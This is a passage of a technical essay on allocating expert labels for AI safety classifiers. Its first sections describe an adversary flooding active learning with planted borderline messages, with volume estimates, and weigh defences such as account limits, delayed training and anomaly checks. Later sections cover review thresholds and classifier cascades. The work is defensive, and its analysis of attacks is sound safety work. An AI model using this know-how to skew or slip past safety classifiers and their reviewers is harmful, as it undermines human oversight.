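The basic weakness should carry over from images to conversations, because any rule that sends the most uncertain cases to experts will favour cases that someone has made to look uncertain. The size of the effect in conversations is much less certain.

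The attack is harder on a chatbot for several reasons. An adversary outside the company can't see the labels, the pool or the exact scores, and may see only whether the system answered, refused or switched to a weaker model. The company usually retrains after a batch of labels rather than after each one, so the adversary gets less feedback. Unlike in the digit experiments, a message also has to make sense to a specialist, who can read the rest of the conversation and reject it.

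Other differences help the adversary. A safety classifier may have far more features than it has expert labels to train on, which makes it closer to the digit task than to the two-dimensional one. People also disagree about borderline requests far more than about handwritten digits, so the labels will contain mistakes. Miller, Hu and colleagues expected mislabelling would probably make the damage last, whereas the classifier had recovered when the labels were correct.

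Specialist classifiers are easier to flood than general ones because they receive less traffic, and they are also the ones that most need expert labels. Suppose a service receives 100 million messages a day and 1% of them are borderline. An adversary would have to send 4 million messages a day to outnumber the real borderline ones four to one, and the company would surely notice. But if the classifier covers only biology, and biology makes up 1% of traffic, 40,000 messages a day would be enough.

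### The 200-label example and mixed selection

Suppose a pool of 100,000 messages contains 1,000 borderline ones, an adversary adds 4,000 planted messages that also look borderline, and experts have time to label 200. If the company draws those 200 at random from the borderline group, about 160 will be planted and 40 will be real borderline cases. To get 200 real ones, experts would have to label about 1,000 messages, which would take more than three weeks at 300 labels a week.

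Drawing at random within the group already helps. If the company instead took the 200 cases closest to the threshold, and the planted ones were closest, all 200 labels would go to them.

Mixed selection spends part of the budget on cases drawn from the whole pool:

| Share drawn from the whole pool | Planted cases | Real borderline cases | Other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 40 | 0 |
| Half | 84 | 21 | 95 |
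| All | 8 | 2 | 190 |

If half the budget is spent on cases drawn at random from the whole pool, the borderline half contains 80 planted cases and the random half about 4. Planted cases then make up 42% of the new training data instead of 80%. The roughly 95 other cases in the random half are mostly easy, but they are examples of ordinary traffic, which limits how far planted cases can skew the classifier.

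The table also shows that this defence reduces the number of real borderline labels from 40 to 21, because there are still four planted cases for every real one. Mixed selection therefore does more to protect the classifier from planted cases than to spare experts from labelling them. It loses the most real borderline cases when there is no attack, since a half-random batch would then contain about 101 of them instead of 200. That loss may still be acceptable with several hundred labels and a high-dimensional classifier, because the earlier evidence suggests that random cases are often better training data at small label budgets.

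The random half does little to uncover unnoticed misuse, which is usually too rare to show up in 100 random labels. Finding it requires the searches, second models and reports described in the previous section.

### Limits per account or cluster

Limiting the number of cases per account can reduce the number of planted cases before labels are assigned. If the adversary's 4,000 cases come from 40 accounts and the company allows one case per account, at most 40 of the 200 labels can go to planted cases. If every real borderline case comes from a different account, the limit leaves 1,000 real cases and 40 planted ones, and a random draw of 200 would include about 8 planted cases.

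The protection depends on how many accounts the adversary controls:

| Adversary's accounts | Planted cases left in the group | Planted cases among 200 labels, on average | Most possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 8 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 200 |
| 4,000 | 4,000 | 160 | 200 |

The limit achieves nothing against an adversary with 4,000 accounts, which is a realistic number. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns in which three Chinese AI laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. The laboratories weren't planting cases for reviewers, but their campaigns show that a well-funded adversary can get around a simple limit. A company can improve the limit by counting linked accounts, such as those that share a payment method, as one source.

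A hospital or security firm may have thousands of staff behind a single business account, so a limit of one case per account would exclude nearly all of their work. Their requests are also the most likely to be ambiguous. A higher limit for verified organisations would help, but it would give adversaries a reason to obtain verified status. Anthropic found that educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups were the pathways people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts, and it has tightened verification for all three.

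A limit on labels can also cause experts to miss misuse that is only visible across several messages. One request for a laboratory protocol may look harmless even when the account's ten requests together don't. The company can keep the limit but show the expert the surrounding messages, so that one verdict covers the whole series. Each verdict then takes longer and exposes more of the user's private conversations.

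Limits per cluster don't depend on identifying accounts. If the 4,000 planted cases are variations on eight requests, a limit of five labels per cluster again leaves at most 40. It is hard to decide how similar two messages must be to belong in the same cluster. If the clusters are too narrow, small changes in wording create new ones. If they are too broad, a nurse's question about a fatal dose may share a cluster with a poisoner's, and five labels won't be enough to train the classifier to distinguish them. When experts disagree within a cluster, the company should probably raise that cluster's limit or split the cluster.

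Neither limit should apply to the random sample the company uses to estimate error rates. Otherwise the estimates would describe an artificial pool in which large customers and common questions barely appear.

### What a "cannot tell" verdict protects

Allowing experts to answer "cannot tell" keeps unclear planted cases out of the training data. Miller, Hu and colleagues made this point against the 2014 demonstration, since a person who can't confidently classify a case may reject it and so defeat the attack. But experts still spend time reading the cases they reject. In the 200-label example, if experts answered "cannot tell" to all 160 planted cases, the classifier would be safe from them but would receive only 40 new labels.

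Letting experts abstain can also undermine entropy-based selection when nobody is attacking. In *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention*, Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan (2026) simulated an expert who answered 40% of questions overall but only 16% of those at the true boundary. Entropy-based selection got labels for only about 20% of the cases it sent, and its avoidable error was about twice that of random selection. When the expert was equally likely to answer easy and hard questions, entropy-based selection had the smaller error.

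Real annotators abstained much less. In the same study, ten people categorised 2,999 consumer complaints. They answered 97.2% of the cases in the tenth with the lowest model uncertainty and 82.7% in the tenth with the highest. Choosing cases by entropy still did better than choosing at random, with a test error of 23.5% against 24.7% at the largest budget. So letting annotators answer "cannot tell" may do little harm, but a large number of unanswerable cases could push a company's results towards the simulated ones. The study used each complaint's reference label whenever a person answered, so it didn't test the effect of wrong answers.

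One remedy is to rank cases by their expected value multiplied by the chance that an expert will answer. In the strongest version of the simulation, such a rule got answers to about 40% of its questions and had roughly half the avoidable error of random choice with 900 questions. It did so by choosing cases farther from the boundary. A safety classifier trained this way could neglect the hard cases that the company hired specialists to label, so the company should probably reserve some labels for them.

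Yan (2016), in *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers*, studied labellers who abstain more often as cases get closer to the true boundary. If the abstention rate rises steadily towards the boundary, an algorithm can locate it from the abstentions alone, even if the labels are unreliable. An adversary who plants unanswerable cases would break that pattern, because experts would abstain in places where honest requests are clear. A company that uses abstentions this way should first compare their rate across accounts and clusters. If most abstentions come from a few sources, they are better evidence about those sources than about the policy boundary.

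### Checks for unusual inputs

Filler is sometimes odd enough for software to detect. The same problem arises without an adversary, since a pool usually contains material unrelated to the task. Zong, Chi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Revisiting Unknowns* that standard selection rules pick too many unrelated images because they look uncertain or novel. A filter can remove them before selection.

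However, a filter can be too strict. Park, Shin and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Query-Net*, found that two methods that prioritised relevant images often did worse than ordinary active learning when the pool contained little irrelevant material, or in later rounds of labelling. Filtering helped most at the start, but later the classifier needed informative cases, and the filters discarded too many of them. Their own method adjusts the balance between relevance and informativeness after each round, using the annotators' decisions about which selected images were relevant. A safety team could use its experts' verdicts similarly, loosening the filter for the next batch if they judged only 2% of the current one to be filler.

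Filtering out unusual cases could do more harm in a safety classifier than in these image tasks, because new kinds of misuse are also unusual, and so are honest questions from a small specialist field or in a rarely used language. A company should therefore use the filter to lower a case's priority rather than delete it, and give experts a small random sample of the downgraded cases. If they find real borderline cases in the sample, the filter is too strict.

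An adversary can also make the filter itself flag useless cases. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) showed on text that false alarms could lower the accuracy of three tampering detectors by an average of 20 to 71 points, depending on the dataset and detector. These false alarms would waste moderators' time and reduce their trust in the detectors.

Experts should record what a rejected case is, even if the safety rule doesn't require it. In a pilot test, Zong and colleagues trained an image classifier on 40 types of object in a pool that also contained 60 irrelevant types. The classifier learned the 40 types best when the irrelevant images kept their true labels, and grouping those images as "unknown" could make it perform worse. By analogy, "garbled text", "fiction" and "copied exam question" are probably more useful labels than a single "irrelevant" label. Adding these labels takes a few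 seconds per case, and an ordinary annotator can often do it.

Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019) note in their review of defences, *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, that a stronger attack may be easier to detect. Four thousand near-identical cases would fill most of an expert batch, but a simple count would reveal them. Forty carefully varied cases would be hard to find and would take up little of the experts' time, though they might still matter as bait.

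### A delay before training

A company can hold new expert labels back until it has checked what they would do to the classifier. Lin, Luley and Xiong (2021), in *Active Learning Under Malicious Mislabeling and Poisoning Attacks*, propose a procedure that works roughly as follows:

1. The company keeps a labelled test set that the adversary can't see or influence.
2. It trains a trial version of the classifier on the old labels plus the new batch.
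3. If accuracy on the protected set holds up, it accepts the new version.
4. If accuracy falls by more than a chosen amount, independent labellers re-examine the batch and discard any case on which they disagree.

They tested this on pictures of aeroplanes and frogs, with one malicious labeller among eleven. Their system reached its target accuracy of 89% with about a third of the data on average, while a baseline that chose cases at random reached only about 50%. Their system also chose cases for variety and added artificial images, so the result doesn't show how much the delay contributed. A malicious labeller is also a different threat from an outsider who sends ambiguous messages.

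Re-examination is much more expensive for safety cases. In the published calculation, people label such images correctly about 94% of the time, so three independent labellers give a better than 99.95% chance that at least one is right. If experts were right about borderline requests only 75% of the time, it would take six of them to reach the same chance, and we still wouldn't know which of them was right. Discarding every disputed case would be worse, because the real borderline cases would be the first to go. For this step, checking the accounts behind the batch may be a better use of time than buying more labels.

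The protected test set needs expert labels too, and a small one can miss real damage. On 200 cases, a two-point drop in accuracy is only four more errors. The company can learn more from the same set by checking which verdicts changed. Four new misses on one toxicology topic are a stronger warning than four scattered changes. Overall accuracy is also the wrong measure for an attack that targets one narrow failure. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis describe attacks in which the attacker wants the classifier to behave normally everywhere else, because a general loss of accuracy would expose the attack.

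The problem is harder when the company doesn't know which of its existing labels are trustworthy, because it then has no reliable baseline for comparing old and new versions. Recording the date, source and selection method of every label takes little effort and lets the company remove a suspect batch later and retrain.

The main drawback of a delay is that the old classifier stays in use. During a two-week delay, it may keep missing a new kind of misuse that the batch would teach it to catch, or keep blocking legitimate users because of a common error that the batch would fix. Experts' verdicts on live cases can still take effect immediately, and the company can act against a particular account while it checks the training data. It could also release urgent corrections early when they come from a trusted report or a random sample, since an adversary has less influence over those sources.

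### Telling planted cases from an honest shift in use

A sudden rise in borderline cases often has an innocent explanation. People ask about a pathogen during an outbreak, and thousands of defenders ask how attackers could exploit a software flaw when it is published. If the company treats these people as adversaries, it will cut expert labels for a topic just when the classifier needs them.

Anthropic detected the copying campaigns partly through shared payment methods, synchronised timing, repetitive prompts and a narrow focus on particular abilities. Individual prompts could look harmless, but the pattern across accounts exposed the campaigns. The same kinds of evidence should help identify planted cases, although nobody in those campaigns was trying to waste expert time.

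| Evidence | Suggests planted cases | Suggests an honest shift |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Linked by payment or other records | Mostly unrelated, including long-standing ones |
| Timing | Synchronised across accounts | Follows news, working hours or term dates |
| Wording | The same structure many times | One topic in many different wordings |
| Other activity | Little besides the borderline requests | A normal mixture of requests |
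| After retraining | New cases appear near the new boundary | Similar requests continue, but fewer are borderline |

The last row may be the most informative because it concerns the adversary's aim. People with an honest question don't care whether the classifier is unsure about it. Once the classifier learns from expert labels on some questions about an outbreak, similar questions should move away from the threshold, but people should keep asking them. Someone who wants to occupy reviewers has to find new cases that look borderline. This difference isn't conclusive either, since a real outbreak may raise new questions every week, and people with disguised requests will also reword them after a refusal.

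None of these signs is enough on its own to show that a cluster was planted. A class of 30 students might match three of the five by sending nearly identical toxicology questions in the same hour through one university's account. The company should therefore use the signs to decide how many labels a cluster gets, and require stronger evidence before it closes anyone's account.

When the evidence is mixed, a small trial can help. The company could send experts ten cases drawn at random from the new cluster and train a separate copy of the classifier on their verdicts. If that copy scores the next week's cases from the same sources clearly and correctly, ten labels may have been enough, whoever sent the messages. If the sources keep producing new borderline cases that experts immediately judge harmless, the company should keep the limit low and investigate the accounts. If experts disagree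 about the ten cases or find some of them harmful, the cluster should get more labels, even if an adversary wrote every message in it.

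## Dividing one budget among several classifiers

The selection methods described so far choose cases for one classifier. A company that runs separate classifiers for biology, self-harm and cyber also has to decide how many expert labels to buy for each.

### What the classifiers share

A virologist can't stand in for a clinician who assesses suicide risk, and neither can judge whether a request for an exploit looks like ordinary penetration testing. An hour of a virologist's time that isn't needed for the biology classifier therefore can't be used for the self-harm classifier. The company can move little between classifiers except money, recruitment effort and the time of generalists, who draft guidelines, remove duplicates and label easy cases.

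A company can't always buy more labels quickly. Suppose its budget would pay for 169 biology labels this month, but the virologists under contract have time for only 120. The company can spend the remaining money on the other classifiers or on recruiting more virologists, though recruiting won't produce any labels this month.

### Why one ranked list fails

The simplest plan is to pool the unlabelled cases from all the classifiers, rank them by uncertainty and send each of the top cases to the right kind of specialist. But uncertainty scores from different classifiers aren't comparable, so most of the budget can go to the wrong classifiers.

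One reason not to rank items from different classifiers by raw uncertainty is that the classifiers may be calibrated differently. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) had six general-purpose language models moderate the same set of about 1,400 items. All six were overconfident, but by very different amounts. Hu corrected each model with a temperature, a number that divides the log-odds of every score, and the best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. A raw score of 99%, which has log-odds of about 4.6, becomes 85% at a temperature of 2.7 and 62% at 9.0. Both items would be near the bottom of a list ranked by raw uncertainty, although the second item's corrected score is not far from 50%.

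A shared list therefore gives too few labels to overconfident classifiers and too many to underconfident ones. A classifier that gave middling scores to everything could take the whole budget. Lek and colleagues found that a classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to whether it is over- or underconfident.

Base rates would distort the list even if every score were a true probability. Suppose one message in 2,000 shows signs of suicidal thinking and one in 100,000 seeks help with a biological weapon (an invented figure). Evidence that multiplies the odds by 1,000 gives a score of 33% in the first case and 1% in the second. The entropy is 0.92 bits for the self-harm message and 0.08 bits for the biology message, so the self-harm message ranks far higher even though the evidence is equally strong. But if the biology classifier blocks at 1%, the biology message is the one at its classifier's threshold.

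Calibrating each classifier separately helps. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) does this for each category of harm, using held-out safe and unsafe examples. But calibrated scores don't reflect how harmful a mistake would be, which differs between classifiers. Ranking by expected harm, as described earlier, would reflect this, but only if the company could measure the harm of a missed weapons request and a missed suicide warning on the same scale.

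Pooling cases into one ranked list can fail even when one model scores them all. Li, Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Benchmarking Multi-Domain Active Learning on Image Classification*, ranked images from several domains, such as sketches and photographs, in one list by margin. Across 12 combinations of domains, this did worse than random choice on overall accuracy in three and on accuracy in the worst domain in five. *Perturbation-Based Two-Stage Multi-Domain Active Learning* (2023) avoids comparing scores across domains by giving each domain its own budget before choosing cases. A company can do the same with its classifiers. Calibration matters much less within one classifier because it usually leaves the ranking unchanged.

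### The two-thirds-power rule

To set those budgets, the company needs an estimate of how much each classifier would gain from more labels. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) notes that test error follows a power law in sample size for a wide class of neural networks. Suppose that a classifier's weighted loss after n labels is

w × a / √n

where w is how much the company cares about errors in that field and a is how much error there is for labels to remove. One more label reduces this loss by about w × a / (2n^(3/2)). If a label costs c, then each extra dollar reduces the loss by

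w × a / (2c × n^(3/2))

If a dollar does more good for biology than for cyber, the company should move money to biology. As biology gets more labels, the next one is worth less, so the company should keep going until a dollar does equal good everywhere. Setting the expression equal across classifiers and solving for n gives

n proportional to (w × a / c)^(2/3)

The table applies the rule to a budget of $60,000 with a = 1 for every classifier. All the inputs are invented.

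| Classifier | Weight | Cost per label | (w/c)^(2/3) | Labels | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 10 | $200 | 0.136 | 169 | $33,800 |
| Self-harm | 5 | $60 | 0.191 | 237 | $14,200 |
| Cyber | 3 | $100 | 0.097 | 120 | $12,000 |

Each classifier's number of labels is its value in the fourth column multiplied by about 1,244, a factor chosen so that the total cost equals the budget. Biology gets more than half the money but fewer labels than self-harm, because each biology label costs over three times as much.

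The cost should be the cost per usable label. If a virology label costs $200 and virologists answer "cannot tell" on a fifth of cases, each usable label costs $250. Similarly, n should include labels the company already has. If the self-harm classifier started with 300 comparable labels, the same $60,000 would buy about 219 labels for biology, 156 for cyber and 8 more for self-harm.

### How far to trust the rule

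The square root is an assumption, but it doesn't affect this example much. If loss falls as 1/n^b, the power in the rule becomes 1/(1 + b). With b = 1, the split is 169, 218 and 131 labels for biology, self-harm and cyber. With b = 1/4, it is 168, 253 and 112. The split would change more if the classifiers had different values of b.

The value of a is harder to know, because the company has no learning curve before it buys labels. It can train on subsets of a pilot sample, measure the error at each size and fit a curve. *How Many Labels Are Enough?* (2026) does this for medical images to estimate whether a target is feasible and what it would cost. But curves from small pilots are noisy. *Slice Tuner* (Tae and Whang, 2020) describes a region at the start of the curve where a model does little better than guessing, though in the authors' experience a few tens of examples are enough to get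 past it. Rare harms make the problem worse, since 30 random cases may include no harmful ones.

A classifier with a high error rate may also gain little from more labels. Suppose the biology classifier's error falls from 30% at 100 labels to 28% at 400, while the cyber classifier's falls from 12% to 7%. Fitting a/√n plus a fixed floor gives a = 0.4 and a floor of 26% for biology, and a = 1 and a floor of 2% for cyber. At equal label counts, adding labels reduces the cyber error rate two and a half times as fast, although biology has the higher error rate at both sizes. The floor may reflect irreducible uncertainty.

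The weights are value judgments, and they matter more than the shape of the curve. Doubling the biology weight from 10 to 20 changes the split to about 201, 178 and 90, so self-harm loses a quarter of its labels. No experiment can determine which weight is right. The person responsible for the budget should choose the weights openly and try several plausible sets to see how much the split changes.

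Catastrophic harms may not belong in the same formula as common ones. If the company gave biology a weight of 10,000 because it considered a biological attack so much worse, biology would get over 99% of the money and self-harm would get four labels. A weight low enough to avoid this might understate how bad the company believes an attack would be. It is probably better to set a separate budget for catastrophic harms, based on the standard their classifiers have to meet, and use the formula to divide the rest.

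### Equal shares, minimums and the worst classifier

The rule's advantage over simpler ones can be small. The table compares several ways to spend the same invented budget.

| Method | Biology labels | Self-harm labels | Cyber labels | Total weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds-power rule | 169 | 237 | 120 | 1.368 |
| At least 150 labels each, then the rule | 158 | 223 | 150 | 1.375 |
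| Equal numbers of labels | 167 | 167 | 167 | 1.394 |
| Equal money | 100 | 333 | 200 | 1.486 |

Splitting the money equally among the classifiers would require an 18% larger budget to do as well as the rule, while buying the same number of labels for each would require only 4% more. Biology has both the highest weight and the highest cost, which partly offset each other. A company with little confidence in its weights would therefore lose little here by buying equal numbers of labels.

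The guaranteed minimum raises the loss by even less, about 0.5%. It protects the cyber classifier if its weight or its value of a was too low. It also provides enough ongoing work to retain a panel of specialists, a benefit the formula doesn't include.

Another option is to minimise the error of the worst classifier. If a = 1 for every classifier, each gets the same number of labels. If a varies and there is no error floor, labels should be proportional to a², so a slow-learning classifier gets a much larger share than under the two-thirds-power rule.

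Li and colleagues compared similar options on images, using one classifier for all domains. Their averages over four datasets show the trade-off:

| Allocation | Mean accuracy across domains | Accuracy in the worst domain |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled list | 57.4% | 48.9% |
| Equal shares | 58.4% | 48.7% |
| In proportion to error | 58.2% | 49.4% |
| Priority to the worst domain | 55.3% | 52.5% |

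Giving priority to the worst domain raised that domain's accuracy by nearly four points over equal shares but lowered mean accuracy by three. On one dataset, this method used most of its labels on infographics, which taught the model little about the other domains, leaving mean accuracy nine points below equal shares. Cyber could likewise take most of a company's labels and lower mean accuracy if its remaining errors depend on information about authorisation that is missing from the text.

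Splitting a label budget equally can work well for one set of tasks and badly for another. In *Label Budget Allocation in Multi-Task Learning*, Sun, Sohn and colleagues (2023) trained one network to name the objects in an image and to outline them, with outlines costing 20 times as much to label. Spending equally on the two tasks improved performance by 19.8%, close to the 21.3% from the best split they found. On a second dataset with five tasks, equal spending ranked sixth of nine methods, with a gain of 1.7% compared with 4.8% for the best.

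None of these studies tests a mix of biology, self-harm and cyber classifiers. The closest work on text is *Active Learning Over Multiple Domains in Natural Language Tasks* (2022), which found that many families of methods couldn't reliably beat random choice. Theory doesn't settle the matter either. In *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (2025), Zhang and Zhou study active learning where the goal is to minimize the worst group's error, and describe research on the problem as scarce.

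### Reallocating as labels arrive

A company can buy labels in rounds instead of fixing the split in advance. After each round, it can re-estimate the learning curves and adjust how it splits the next round's labels.

A simple adaptive rule can stop collecting labels for a classifier too early. If the first 20 cyber examples happen to be easy, the rule stops requesting cyber labels and never collects the ones that would reveal the mistake. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) addresses this by assuming that each task's difficulty is near the top of the range that is plausible given its results so far. That range is wide for a task with few labels, so the method keeps requesting more labels for it.

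They tested the method on estimating averages, such as the mean answer to a survey question, by combining AI predictions with human responses. The variance of these estimates falls as 1/n, so the ideal allocation uses a square root instead of the two-thirds power. In a simulation, their method's expected error was 3.4% above the ideal allocation's, compared with 36.4% for equal shares. The method matched the accuracy of equal shares with up to 22.7% fewer human labels in simulation, but only 4.5% fewer on a real survey of 68 questions. The smaller saving may be a better guide for a company whose classifiers have similar costs and difficulty.

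Tae and Whang tested reallocation on training data. They divided images of clothing into ten categories and used learning curves to decide how many to add to each. Allocating the whole budget according to the first estimate of the curves reduced the loss from 0.423 to 0.327, while adding images in rounds and updating the curves between them reduced it to about 0.30. They added 2,203 images to one category when they used a single estimate, and 1,239 to 1,495 when they updated it. Even with 30 starting images per category and very noisy curves, reallocation gave a loss of 0.475, compared with 0.508 for equal shares.

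Their method also limits how much the ratio between the largest and smallest categories can change in each round. A similar limit would suit expert labelling, because a company can't double its panel of virologists one month and halve it the next.

### How planted cases can move the budget

Adaptive reallocation lets an adversary weaken one classifier by attacking another. Someone who wants help with a pathogen could submit ambiguous cyber requests so that the cyber classifier appears to need more labels and the company takes money from the biology classifier to fund them.

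Suppose the planted cases double the estimate of a for cyber in the $60,000 example. Under the two-thirds-power rule, cyber rises from 120 labels to 171 and biology falls from 169 to 151. If the company instead minimises the worst classifier's error, cyber rises from 167 to 364 and biology falls from 167 to 91. An adversary can gain more from a rule that responds more strongly to apparent difficulty. A pooled list could be even worse, since enough planted cyber cases would fill the top.

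The company can estimate a from randomly drawn cases, which contain a smaller share of planted requests. The guaranteed minimum and the limit on changes per round also reduce the damage. With a minimum of 150 labels, biology couldn't fall to 91, whatever happened in cyber. If one classifier's apparent need suddenly rises, the company should check the accounts behind the new cases before it moves any money.

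### When a label for one classifier helps another

The calculations so far assume that a biology label helps only the biology classifier. This is roughly true if the company trains each classifier separately on its own data. If the classifiers share an underlying model that learns from all the labels, one label can help several of them.

Sun and colleagues found a large benefit of this kind. With equal money for both tasks, outlining objects improved by 21.4%. When they removed the object names and kept the same number of outlines, it improved by only 8.7%. But on their second dataset, spending the whole budget on finding keypoints (distinctive points in an image) made performance on one of the other tasks 8% worse.

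A company can estimate the transfer from one task to another by comparing two gains. For biology and chemistry classifiers, it could measure how much a batch of biology labels improves the chemistry classifier, then how much an equal batch of extra chemistry labels improves it. If the gains are 2 points and 8 points, the ratio is 0.25, and the company could count four biology labels as roughly one chemistry label when it divides the budget. A negative ratio would be a reason to train the two classifiers separately.

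Transfer between classifiers is most likely where their subjects overlap, as biology and chemistry do in toxicology. It is probably small between virology and suicide risk. Labels that identify text as fiction, exam questions or news reports may help every classifier, and generalists can supply them.

A message can also be worth sending to two kinds of specialist. Jung, Kang and Han (2026) argue in *Deconstructing Multi-Task Active Learning* that the value of the second label depends on why the model is uncertain. That label mostly repeats the first if one cause, such as an unfamiliar language, makes both scores uncertain, but it adds different information if the causes are independent. Taking this into account when choosing images raised their overall gain over random choice only from 9.4% to 10.5%. Avoiding images on which the tasks pulled the shared model in opposite directions worked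 less well than ignoring the conflict. All their tests used images, and the differences between methods narrowed when they started from a pretrained model, as a safety team normally would.

Buying labels in stages may also help. *GLiGuard* (2026) trains one model on several moderation tasks and uses GPT-4.1 to add detailed labels, such as the category of harm, only to cases already labeled "unsafe". A company could have generalists sort cases first and pay specialists to label only those that need them, as long as it also sends specialists a random sample of the cases the generalists cleared.

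When classifiers share labels, the records must show which rule each label applies to, because a message can be harmless under one rule and harmful under another. A toxicologist who clears a question about a lethal dose has decided only that it doesn't help anyone make a weapon. The person asking may still be suicidal, so the self-harm label should stay blank until a clinician has judged the message. Recording the message as harmless for every classifier would train the self-harm classifier to ignore the kind of message that is most important for it to catch.

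## Sending live cases to experts for a decision

For each live case, a company can allow the request, block it or pay an expert to decide. The formula behind the operating threshold compares only the two automatic actions, allowing and blocking. Once the company sets a price for a review, it can also work out which cases are worth sending to an expert.

### The review band

Let R be the cost of a review, including the specialist's fee and the harm done by making people wait. As before, allowing a request costs p × M on average and blocking it costs (1 − p) × F. If the expert is always right, review is cheaper than both when

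R / M < p < 1 − R / F

If a false block costs 10, a miss costs 1,000 and a review costs 2, the company should escalate cases with a probability of harm between 0.2% and 80%. Below 0.2%, harmful requests are so rare that reviewing every case costs more than letting the harmful ones through. Above 80%, blocking every request costs less than reviewing them all to find the few harmless ones. If a queue raises the cost of a review to 6, the range shrinks to 0.6%–40%. Above a cost of 9.9, no case is worth reviewing, because the better of automatically allowing or blocking a request never has a higher expected cost than that.

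Expert review saves the most at the operating threshold, where the expected cost of an automatic decision is highest. For a request with a 95% chance of being harmful, the company would pay 2 for a review to avoid an expected cost of 0.5, so the requests that look most dangerous need expert review the least.

A company is more likely to know how many cases its experts can handle than what R should be. If 100 cases a day fall between 0.2% and 80% and the experts have time for 40, the company can raise R until only about 40 remain. Those will be the cases where the automatic decision has the highest expected cost.

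Like uncertainty sampling, the band relies on the classifier's scores. A harmful request scored at 0.05% therefore never reaches an expert, while a planted case scored at 1% goes to the front of the queue.

### When the expert can be wrong

Suppose an expert is right about 95% of harmful cases and 95% of harmless ones, and the company follows every verdict. The cost of a review then includes the expert's own mistakes:

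R + 0.05 × p × M + 0.05 × (1 − p) × F

The table shows which cases are worth escalating at different levels of accuracy.

| Expert's accuracy | Band if a review costs 2 | Band if a review costs 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2%–80% | 0.6%–40% |
| 95% | 0.26%–12.6% | 0.68%–5.9% |
| 90% | 0.33%–6.4% | 0.78%–2.8% |
| 75% | 0.60%–2.1% | None |

A small expert error rate barely changes the lower limit but sharply reduces the upper one, because some of the expert's errors are misses, and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false block. For a case with a 50% chance of harm, the expected loss is 5 from blocking it, but would be 25 from the expert's misses alone.

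The company could treat the verdict as evidence instead of simply following it. A "harmless" verdict from this expert divides the odds of harm by 19. A case that started at 50% would still have a 5% chance of being harmful, so the company should still block it. If a second expert independently agreed, the chance would fall to about 0.3%, low enough to allow the request. But the fees and the remaining mistakes would use up nearly all of the saving.

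The clinicians who scored responses for OpenAI agreed with each other 71–77% of the time. Agreement doesn't measure accuracy, but if experts are right only about that often on borderline requests, a single verdict is useful only in a very narrow range of cases. A company that wants experts to overturn blocks on serious topics probably needs two experts per case, or one with more information than the classifier had.

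### Learning to defer

The table assumes that an expert is equally good at every case. In reality a virologist may be nearly always right about laboratory methods and no better than the classifier at guessing who sent a message. Learning to defer is a family of methods that train a system to hand over a case when the person is more likely to be right than the model is:

P(expert is right | case) > P(classifier is right | case)

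Suppose a classifier has an 80% chance of being right about a request full of laboratory jargon, and a virologist has a 98% chance. On a request to develop an exploit, with no sign of who is asking, the classifier and a penetration tester each have a 55% chance. A rule based on the classifier's uncertainty would escalate the exploit request, where the expert is no more accurate. Learning to defer would escalate the laboratory request, where the expert is more likely to be right. The two approaches choose the same cases only if the expert is equally reliable on every case.

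The idea comes from *Predict Responsibly* (2017), which trains the model to improve the final output of the model and the human together, not just the model's. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) showed how to do this with a sample of past expert decisions. The classifier gets an extra possible answer, "defer", which is rewarded in training whenever the expert was right about that example, so training can focus on the cases the classifier will keep.

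Training such a system requires cases that have both an individual expert's verdict and a more trustworthy answer, such as a panel's verdict. Few companies will have many such cases for biology. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) makes better use of small samples by training one model to predict whether each expert on a team will be right. The method needs only one expert's verdict per training case. A safety team would also have to replace accuracy with a measure that weights errors by their severity, since the rule above treats a miss and a false block as equally bad.

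An expert's reliability also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues built a system that estimates the expert's current accuracy from the time and from recent right and wrong answers. On a set of tweets, with a simulated expert whose accuracy steadily declined, the system raised the combined accuracy of the expert and classifier from 90.7% to 92.1%. The gain may be smaller for real reviewers, because the simulated expert was no better at some tweets than at others, and Mou and colleagues chose declines steep enough to change whether the expert or the classifier was better.

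*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) assumes that experts tire only from the cases they handle. If so, each unnecessary escalation makes the expert's decision on the next necessary one slightly less reliable, and R should also include this loss of reliability.

### Screening with a cheaper model first

A stronger model can replace the expert, at so little cost that the review band becomes very wide. If a model's second opinion cost 0.01 on the same scale and were always right, the band would run from 0.001% to 99.9%. No model is always right, but the calculation explains why companies use cascades, in which a cheap classifier screens everything and passes anything suspicious to a better one.

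*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes such a cascade at Anthropic. The screening classifier can raise many false alarms because it escalates suspicious exchanges instead of refusing them. In an early version, the screening model cost about a third as much to run as the stronger model and passed about 10% of traffic to it. Screening therefore accounted for about 77% of the total cost, and running the stronger model on everything would have cost more than twice as much as the cascade.

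The final version reduced the compute needed for screening by using a probe, a very small classifier that takes the chatbot's internal activations as input. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the whole system adds about 1% to compute and refused 0.05% of production traffic.

That is still 500 refusals in every million exchanges. A specialist panel making 300 decisions a week would need nearly two weeks to check them, so the people at the end of a cascade must handle a much narrower band of cases than the models before them.

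A cascade also can't catch a harmful request that the screening classifier clears. If the screen sends 95% of harmful requests to the stronger model, and that model catches 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%. The company should therefore set the screen's threshold very low and check a random sample of the requests it clears.

### Predicting which verdicts are wrong

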